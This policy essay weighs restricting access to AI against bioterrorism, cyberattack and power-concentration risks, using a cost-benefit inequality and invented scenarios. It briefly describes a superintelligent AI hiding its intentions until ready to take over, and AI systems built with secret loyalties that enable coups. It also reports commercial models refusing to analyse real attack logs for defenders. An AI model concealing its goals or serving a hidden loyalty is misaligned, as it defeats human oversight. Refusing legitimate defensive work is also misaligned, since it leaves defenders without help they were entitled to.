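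$$0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%$$

That is about one in 120, and a leak doesn't change it. The figure somewhat overstates how well resilience works, because a person clever enough to evade one check is more likely than others to evade the next.

Nonproliferation may also create new dangers. If most products relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only employees of a few companies would have the deep access that some safety research needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation for long, since the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling.

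*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, concludes that restricting access to AI can delay its spread by a few months at most. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though bombs need enriched uranium, which is scarce. AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. For a longer delay, a government would have to license models, limit what researchers publish and perhaps control where they travel.

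The essay describes how the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. The government imposed export controls, proposed a back door into private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The precedent shows that governments can badly misjudge a technology with many good uses. It is less relevant to a tool that could cause a pandemic, because nobody could kill millions of people with encryption.

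The phishing example is convincing for tasks that innocent people do all the time. It is less convincing for specialised virology requests, which few people outside the field have reason to make. Refusals have also become less brittle since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that their brittleness was unlikely to be fixable. Companies now look for patterns across a user's conversations, which gives them some of the context that a single request lacks but reduces users' privacy, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

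### When there is no later step

Narayanan and Kapoor say that whatever protects people from bioterrorism today will also protect them from bioterrorists with AI. The same kinds of defence would be needed, but they would have to be stronger. If AI raised the number of attempts a thousandfold, checks that stop nine attempts in ten would no longer be enough. Downstream defences also have to be built before they can work, and early in 2026 US law did not even require companies that sell DNA to check their customers. Once somebody has released a contagious disease, the remaining steps are isolation, treatment and vaccination, which begin after people have fallen ill.

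Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation looks appealing, and may even be necessary, if AI becomes superintelligent. Their advice against it depends on their forecast that AI will remain a more ordinary technology. They recommend that governments prepare to change course if that forecast proves wrong.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a different reason for waiting. He argues that the public resists precautions before a disaster and demands them afterwards, so campaigners should press for early action only where waiting for a first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this applies to a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think it applies to criminal hacking, because governments would react to billions of dollars of damage long before the internet collapsed.

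Alexander finds bioterrorism harder to judge but thinks it probably fails the test too. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and he expects governments to panic and ban open models as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills two people.

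Alexander also gives the best objection to this argument, which is that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no small attack before AI makes much deadlier ones possible. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the deadliness of attacks doubled every four months, going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly would take about nine doublings, or three years. The chance of at least one attack in those three years would be 26% if attacks happened once a decade on average, and 95% if they happened once a year. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would bring the chance closer to 95%.

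Even then, somebody would have to discover that the attacker had used AI. A ban would also come too late for models that people had already downloaded. Waiting for a warning is therefore safer for closed models, which a company can switch off the same day.

### More defenders than attackers

The second argument is that although AI multiplies what one person can do, most people are not attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what makes it fail. Google added language models to its fuzzing tools for open-source software and found flaws more effectively. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, automatic tools were already far better than unaided people at finding flaws. Anyone, including criminals, could download them for free, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders had deeper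 access to the systems they were testing.

Suppose 100 defenders and one attacker are searching the same program, which has 500 flaws. Each person is equally likely to be the first to find any given flaw, and AI makes a person ten times as fast.

| Who has AI | Chance that the attacker finds a flaw first | Flaws out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 in 101 | 5 |
| Everybody | 1 in 101 | 5 |
| Only the attacker | 10 in 110 | 45 |
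| Only the defenders | 1 in 1,001 | 0.5 |

Giving everyone AI does not change the odds. The third row is the result to avoid, and it could happen if a rule kept AI from law-abiding people while the attacker used a stolen or illegal copy. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came close to this, since the defenders could not use the attackers' main model. The companies' schemes for vetted users aim for the fourth row. The argument from numbers is therefore a strong objection to keeping AI from defenders but a weak objection to restrictions that still give them access. However, vetting leaves out defenders who never apply, such as a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that thousands of companies use.

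Having many defenders helps so much in this example because of how software works. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, and defenders can start before the program is on sale. When one defender finds a flaw and writes a fix, known as a patch, everybody can have a copy at almost no cost, so the other 99 defenders don't have to find that flaw themselves.

Moderna, an American drug company, settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about eleven months later. The company first had to make doses, test them for safety and run a trial with about 30,000 volunteers, which could not end until enough of them had caught the disease. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened the process by less than 1%. A thousand more designers would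 not have shortened it further, because they would all have had to wait for a trial.

AI could still help at other points. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to improve the screening of DNA orders. It could also help by choosing designs that are less likely to fail in trials or by recognising an outbreak sooner. The time saved could matter a great deal, since an outbreak that doubles every week grows 16-fold in four weeks. But, as with smallpox, somebody still has to give each person a dose, while the disease spreads by itself.

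### Slow defence and weak points

Defence can be slow in software as well. A patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it can help attackers find the flaw on computers that haven't been patched. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk. It also says that when the first internet worms appeared, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Security recovered, but the people attacked in the meantime bore the losses.

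The total number of defenders matters less than the number at the weakest point. At a small town's waterworks, one person with other duties may look after the computers. Thousands of engineers at a software company can write the patch, but that one person has to find a time to shut down the pumps and install it. The essay calls for governments to pay for AI-assisted testing at such places and to reward outsiders who find flaws there. It concedes that the US government has done little of this, and suggests that restrictions may appeal to politicians partly because a president acting alone can order them.

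Defenders may also have to succeed everywhere. If each of 1,000 hospitals has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a serious break-in for a year, the chance that all of them do is 37%. A break-in at one hospital still leaves the other 999 working, and patients can go elsewhere. With a contagious disease, one failure can undo successes in other places, as happened when refugees brought smallpox back to Bangladesh. The defenders' advantage in numbers is therefore most reassuring where fixes are easy to copy and failures stay local, and least so for pandemics.

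### Why rulers have needed other people

The third argument concerns who would have AI if most people couldn't. It relies on an observation about power from *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which La Boétie wrote as a French law student around 1552. He argued that a tyrant is kept in power by five or six people who have his ear and share in the plunder, rather than by guards and weapons. Six hundred people profit under those six, and they promote six thousand more to govern provinces and manage money. Ultimately, millions of people each gain a little from the tyranny. People close to the tyrant can also turn on him. La Boétie observed that more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by their guards. His remedy was for people to stop cooperating.

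Hume reached a similar conclusion in the eighteenth century, in *Of the First Principles of Government*. The governed always have more force than their rulers, so rulers need their subjects to believe that the government serves their interests or has a right to its power. Hume applied this even to military despotism. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his own guards. Hume wrote that a tyrant is a single man, and "his bodily force can reach but a small way". Grace says much the same of an isolated genius.

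The need for cooperation has not prevented tyranny, since fear and reward usually secure enough of it. The Soviet Union found tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons in secret. The need for cooperation matters most when somebody tries to take power and subordinates have to choose a side. In August 1991, members of the Soviet leadership tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Their attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building in Moscow where the opposition had gathered.

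Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove the need for such cooperation and so make coups easier. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways this could happen. An army might train its AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. A company or a foreign power might build systems with a secret loyalty to one person, and those systems might pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build. A group with much better AI than anyone else might break into many military systems at once. In each case the plotters would need few or no soldiers who could refuse an order.

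Power could also shift without a coup. Governments now have a financial incentive to keep citizens healthy and productive, because citizens pay taxes. 80,000 Hours fears that this incentive would weaken if AI companies provided most of a government's revenue.

These are forecasts, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some of them may sound far-fetched. The military routes require armies to give AI systems control over much of their force, and commanders have reason to distrust a weapon that might obey someone else. The guide also lists developments that could spread power more widely, including strong competition between AI companies and better tools for direct democracy. The danger would grow as armies and ministries replaced people with AI, which is more a reason to watch those decisions than to expect a coup soon.

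### The same premise applied to the powerful

This argument and the case for restricting access share a main premise, that AI will let people carry out unpopular projects, such as seizing a country, without needing anyone's help. Like Grace, 80,000 Hours points to the size of the Manhattan Project, and it adds that Amazon needs 1.5 million people. The organisers of anything so large have had to convince their workers that it was at least acceptable. Supporters of restriction fear that a terrorist will no longer need to convince anyone, while their opponents have the same fear about a president, a general or the head of an AI company.

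If the premise is true, it may matter more for people who are already powerful. A terrorist who no longer needs helpers still has to find money, materials and a place to work without attracting attention. A defence minister already has these, and mainly lacks the cooperation of the people who would carry out a coup. AI that replaced that cooperation would remove the minister's main remaining obstacle but only one of the terrorist's. There are far fewer ministers than potential terrorists, but a larger share of ministers probably want more power than they have.

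A restriction can therefore reduce one danger while increasing the other. Keeping the best models for vetted organisations makes them harder for a terrorist to use, but it widens the gap between those organisations and everybody else.

### Ownership and the open-weights letter

In 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred others signed an open letter supporting open-weights AI, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander calls this position ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

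The case for open weights doesn't depend on the signatories' motives, although some have an obvious commercial interest. People who run their own models need chips like Nvidia's and often get the models from Hugging Face. Alexander describes the choice as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". A yeoman farmed his own land, while a serf worked a lord's land on the lord's terms. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer decides later, but a customer of a closed service can lose access when the company changes its rules, raises its prices or comes under government pressure.

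Alexander is neutral on open weights. He doubts they can last, because he expects a disaster to lead governments to ban them. But he thinks that without them, the ways to keep people independent are fewer and harder, so supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

### Equal access and unequal computing power

Someone who owns a model still has less power than a large company. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between having an AI agent, having a good one and having many. Gaps in these compound, since a thousand good agents can do far more than one poor one. They may also matter more than earlier gaps in access to computers, because agents act for their owners and compete directly with other people's agents. Sharp and colleagues cite studies of automated negotiation in which more capable agents consistently outperformed weaker ones.

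Open weights help with the first two gaps but hardly help with the third. If a household spends $20 a month on computing and a company spends $20 million, the company can run a million times as many copies of the same model, whether they download it or rent it. Running a downloaded model well also takes equipment and skill that most people lack. A closed service is easier to use but makes its customers dependent on the provider. Sharp and colleagues conclude that neither way of releasing a model is inherently fairer. Alexander adds that the owner of an open model can use it but can't improve it much, because that takes computing power that only large companies have. He estimates that the best closed models stay about six months ahead.

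How much this inequality matters depends on the task. One copy is enough to explain a contract, prepare an appeal against a tax bill or check a minister's claim against the published figures. A person with one copy is much less vulnerable to people who know more, even if those people have a million copies. But one copy is little use when the outcome depends on volume. If a company's agents send 100,000 plausible letters to a public consultation, a resident whose agent helped to write one good letter may go unheard.

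An open model on a laptop would do even less against a coup by automated weapons. Wide access would help mainly beforehand, by letting outsiders look for hidden loyalties in the systems that armies and ministries plan to use. 80,000 Hours thinks such loyalties would be hardest to detect if one company's AI were far ahead of everyone else's and only a few people could use it. To find them, outsiders would need access to those systems and an AI nearly as good as the developer's. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and independent auditors could have both without the whole public having them.

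## When a restriction prevents more harm than it causes

Supporters and opponents of restricting access to AI mostly weigh the same costs and benefits, and differ over how large each one is. A restriction is worth having if it averts more harm than it causes:

$$H \times L > (B + D + P) \times T$$

- $H$ is the harm from misuse that the restriction averts in each month that it works. It depends on the number of attacks in the model of expected attacks and on how bad each one is.
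- $L$ is the number of months for which the restriction keeps the capability away from people who would misuse it.
- $B$ is the monthly value of the ordinary uses it blocks.
- $D$ is the monthly harm that defenders could have prevented if they had had access.
- $P$ is the expected monthly harm from concentrating power in the organisations that keep access.
- $T$ is the number of months for which the rule stays in force.

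All the amounts have to be in one unit, such as dollars, which means putting a price on lives. If $L$ and $T$ are equal, they cancel, so the length of the restriction affects the size of the net benefit or harm but not whether the restriction is worth having. They often differ because a rule stays in force after attackers find a way around it. It then harms law-abiding people as much as before but prevents very little harm.

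The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives an example of $D$. Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the company's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse records of the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open model, on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

Commey's version of the calculation adds a one-time loss for anything that can't be undone. Publishing a model's weights carries this loss, and keeping them closed can too if thieves break into the provider or a government captures it.

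### How long a restriction holds

A restriction on one company's model stops working for an attacker as soon as that attacker has something equally good. The attacker might download an open model, steal the closed one, or buy access through a middleman. Several routes together are quicker than any one of them. Suppose the wait for an open equivalent averages six months and the wait for stolen access averages twelve. If the two are independent and equally likely to end in any month, the average wait for whichever comes first is

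$$\frac{1}{1/6 + 1/12} = 4 \text{ months}$$

Commey's main point is that $L$ differs from person to person. A state agency has routes that an amateur lacks, and a well-funded criminal group may have them too. An amateur may be unable to run even a published model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips.

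For most people without special routes, $L$ depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. For each day, its researchers measured how long it had been since the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model, using an index that combines many tests. The gap was six months when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher. Their earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

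The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. It also notes that companies don't always release their strongest closed models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

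AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only cyber tasks. It puts two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks it matched one from the previous November, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it is based on few simulations. AISI also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

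Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, which is no shorter: open models trail by 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened, but it gives no sign that the gap is about to close.

Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that, because open models had progressed, the debate over access to Anthropic's restricted model no longer mattered much. That would follow if a delay of about half a year were useless.

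### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes using the delay before widely available models catch up with the best ones to prepare for misuse. She calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, so how much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it.

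According to Toner, a government can track who is building the most advanced systems by watching the few organisations with enormous computing clusters, and there will still be few of them next year. Stopping anyone from having a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets harder because that capability gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Preventing misuse means controlling a fixed capability, so Toner expects any attempt to do it indefinitely to become more intrusive and less effective.

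She would use the time to train the operators of power grids and waterworks, build the best models into defensive software, plan for recovery after a large cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease detection. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had argued for similar preparation, partly because controlling who develops AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

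Toner supports modest delays in publishing models because they give defenders more time to prepare. Better forecasting also gives them more time. If tests show that a dangerous capability is six months away, and open models gain it six months after the first closed model does, defenders have a year.

They may still be too slow. Commey works out the chance that a defender finishes before an attacker gets an equivalent tool. If both waits are random in the way described above, and the restriction lasts as long as it is needed, the chance is

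$$\frac{\text{attacker's average wait}}{\text{attacker's average wait} + \text{defender's average wait}}$$

If the attacker takes six months on average and the defender takes twelve, the defender finishes first one time in three. If the attacker averages three months and the defender two years, the defender finishes first one time in nine, and extending the restriction doesn't help because attackers have other routes. Commey therefore recommends judging early access for defenders by what they have done, such as testing patches and protecting particular systems, rather than by how many months have passed.

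Even well-maintained software is vulnerable after a security fix is published but before users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks during that period. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Waterworks and power grids install fixes far more slowly, so they stay vulnerable for longer.

Toner admits that her approach may fail if AI advances very fast or several new threats arrive together. She also limits it to misuse by people and says she is much less confident that societies could adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

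The next three cases use invented numbers, in millions of dollars a month, to show how the answer changes with the kind of danger.

### Case one: knowledge spreads but materials stay scarce

Suppose AI raises the number of malicious people who know how to make a certain pathogen from 10 to 100, and expected harm rises in proportion, from $10 million to $100 million a month. A broad restriction on AI for biology would bring expected harm back to $10 million, preventing $90 million of harm a month, so $H$ is 90. The restriction would also cause $20 million of harm a month by blocking research, weakening defence and concentrating power. If the restriction ends when it stops working, $L$ equals $T$, and the restriction is clearly worth having.

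Suppose everyone who makes the pathogen has to order DNA, and suppliers catch 19 out of 20 dangerous orders. With AI freely available, expected harm is $5 million a month. Restricting AI would reduce it to $0.5 million, so $H$ is now 4.5. The restriction still costs 20, so with screening in place it is no longer worth having. A narrower rule that refused only specialised virology requests might still be worth having if it averted the same 4.5 at a cost of 1.

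Controls on materials therefore fit this case best, with a restriction on AI to cover the time before those controls take effect. Controls on materials also keep working after an open model matches the restricted one.

To screen an order, a company compares the requested genetic sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and staff examine any match. They can also check who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose. Nearly every supplier has to screen orders, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Screening also works best against known dangers, which is one reason to expect it to be less effective once AI can help design new ones.

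President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included rules on screening, as Toner mentions, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. Early in 2026, no US law required companies to screen, according to Transformer. In the European Union, the Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act, which will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. The rules in either place may have changed later in 2026.

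### Case two: a hundred times more attackers while defence lags

Suppose AI enables a hundred times as many people to break into hospitals and small utilities, and expected harm rises from $1 million a month to $100 million. No physical input limits these attacks. Defenders need 12 months to bring the harm back down to $1 million a month. An open model will give attackers the same capability after six months, whether or not the closed model is restricted. Limiting the closed model to vetted users costs $45 million a month: $30 million from blocked uses, $10 million from lost defence and $5 million from concentrated power.

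What matters is how many months attackers have the capability before the defences are ready. Each of those months costs an extra $99 million.

| Rule | Exposed months | Harm averted | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction; defenders start at once | 12 | None | None |
| Six months; defenders start at once | 6 | 594 | 270 |
| Six months; defenders wait until attacks begin | 12 | 0 | 270 |
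| Two years; defenders start at once | 6 | 594 | 1,080 |

The second and third rows contain the same restriction, which is worth having only if defenders use the delay to prepare. If they wait, the 12 bad months begin half a year later. In the inequality, $L$ should therefore count only the months defenders spend preparing. A restriction that also denied defenders access could be just as useless. If they then needed 18 months instead of 12, attackers would again have 12 months before the defences were ready.

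Temporary limits on users fit this case, provided that defenders get access first. The limits should be temporary because, as the fourth row shows, an unchanged rule has caused more harm than it prevented after about 13 months. Somebody has to set an end date or a review in advance, because the company selling access may have little reason to end the restriction. Commey points out that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer. He adds that a developer can also have selfish reasons to publish too much, such as undercutting a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

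User limits also suit this case because most of the people whom AI has made capable of harm lack the skill or money to find a substitute, so the limits delay them longest. The limits would do much less against a state agency that could steal the model.

### Case three: a powerful person no longer needs accomplices

Suppose a defence minister wants to seize power and needs 20 commanders to obey, each of whom has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. If obedient AI systems take over the work of 15 commanders, the chance that the other five all obey is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

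Limiting public access doesn't reduce this danger, because the minister already has access. $H$ is therefore zero for this danger, and the restriction fails the test no matter how long it lasts. The restriction may even increase $P$ if it denies access to people who could have examined the army's systems for hidden loyalties.

A suitable rule would put a check on the people who control the AI. Suppose the law gives ten independent people, such as judges, auditors and officers outside the minister's command, the power to stop the systems from carrying out an order, and each has the same 20% chance of refusing. The minister now needs 15 people to cooperate instead of five, and the chance of success falls to $0.8^{15}$, or about 3.5%.

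This works only if the ten are independent. If a minister can appoint, threaten or mislead them, including them adds very few people who might refuse, just as the Soviet weapons programme had 60,000 workers but gained few informers. The systems must also obey a refusal, and a veto can't protect people from an administrator who is able to switch it off.

### The input that changes the answer most

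The answers in the first two cases depend on $H$. In the first, once DNA suppliers screened their orders, the broad restriction averted harm of 4.5 and caused harm of 20. If the pathogen did five times as much harm, the restriction would avert 22.5 and be worth having alongside screening. In the second, the six-month rule averts $99 million of harm a month and costs $45 million, so it would not be worth having if $H$ were less than about 45% as large.

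Real uncertainty about $H$ is far greater than that. Changing the share of people willing to attack from one in a million to one in a billion divides $H$ by a thousand. Severity adds more uncertainty, because a contagious disease may infect a few people or millions. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary much less. Those published since late 2025 range from about 3 to 10 months. A 2024 Epoch AI report, cited by Özcan and colleagues, gave a range of about 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

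Commey's results are consistent with this. He compared four policies: closed access, early access for defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost no safeguards. He tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs and recorded which policy did best each time. The table shows how often closed access did best when one input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

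| Input | Closed access best, lowest quarter | Closed access best, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people who depend on easy access | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of openness | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Speed at which well-equipped attackers find a substitute | 25.3% | 12.9% |

Publication with safeguards did best in 43.6% of all the combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3%, closed access in 18.3% and publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument, so these percentages are not the chances that each policy is right. With wider ranges, closed access did best in 32.3% of the combinations. The ordering in the table is more informative than the percentages, though it also depends on how wide a range he gave each input.

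The gap between open and closed models is the easiest input to measure, since anyone can test both kinds, and several organisations have done so. According to Commey, nobody has measured how many people public release would newly enable to attack, or how much harm they would do. Uplift trials on ordinary volunteers provide little evidence about either. So two people who agree that open models are six months behind can still reach opposite conclusions about the same restriction.
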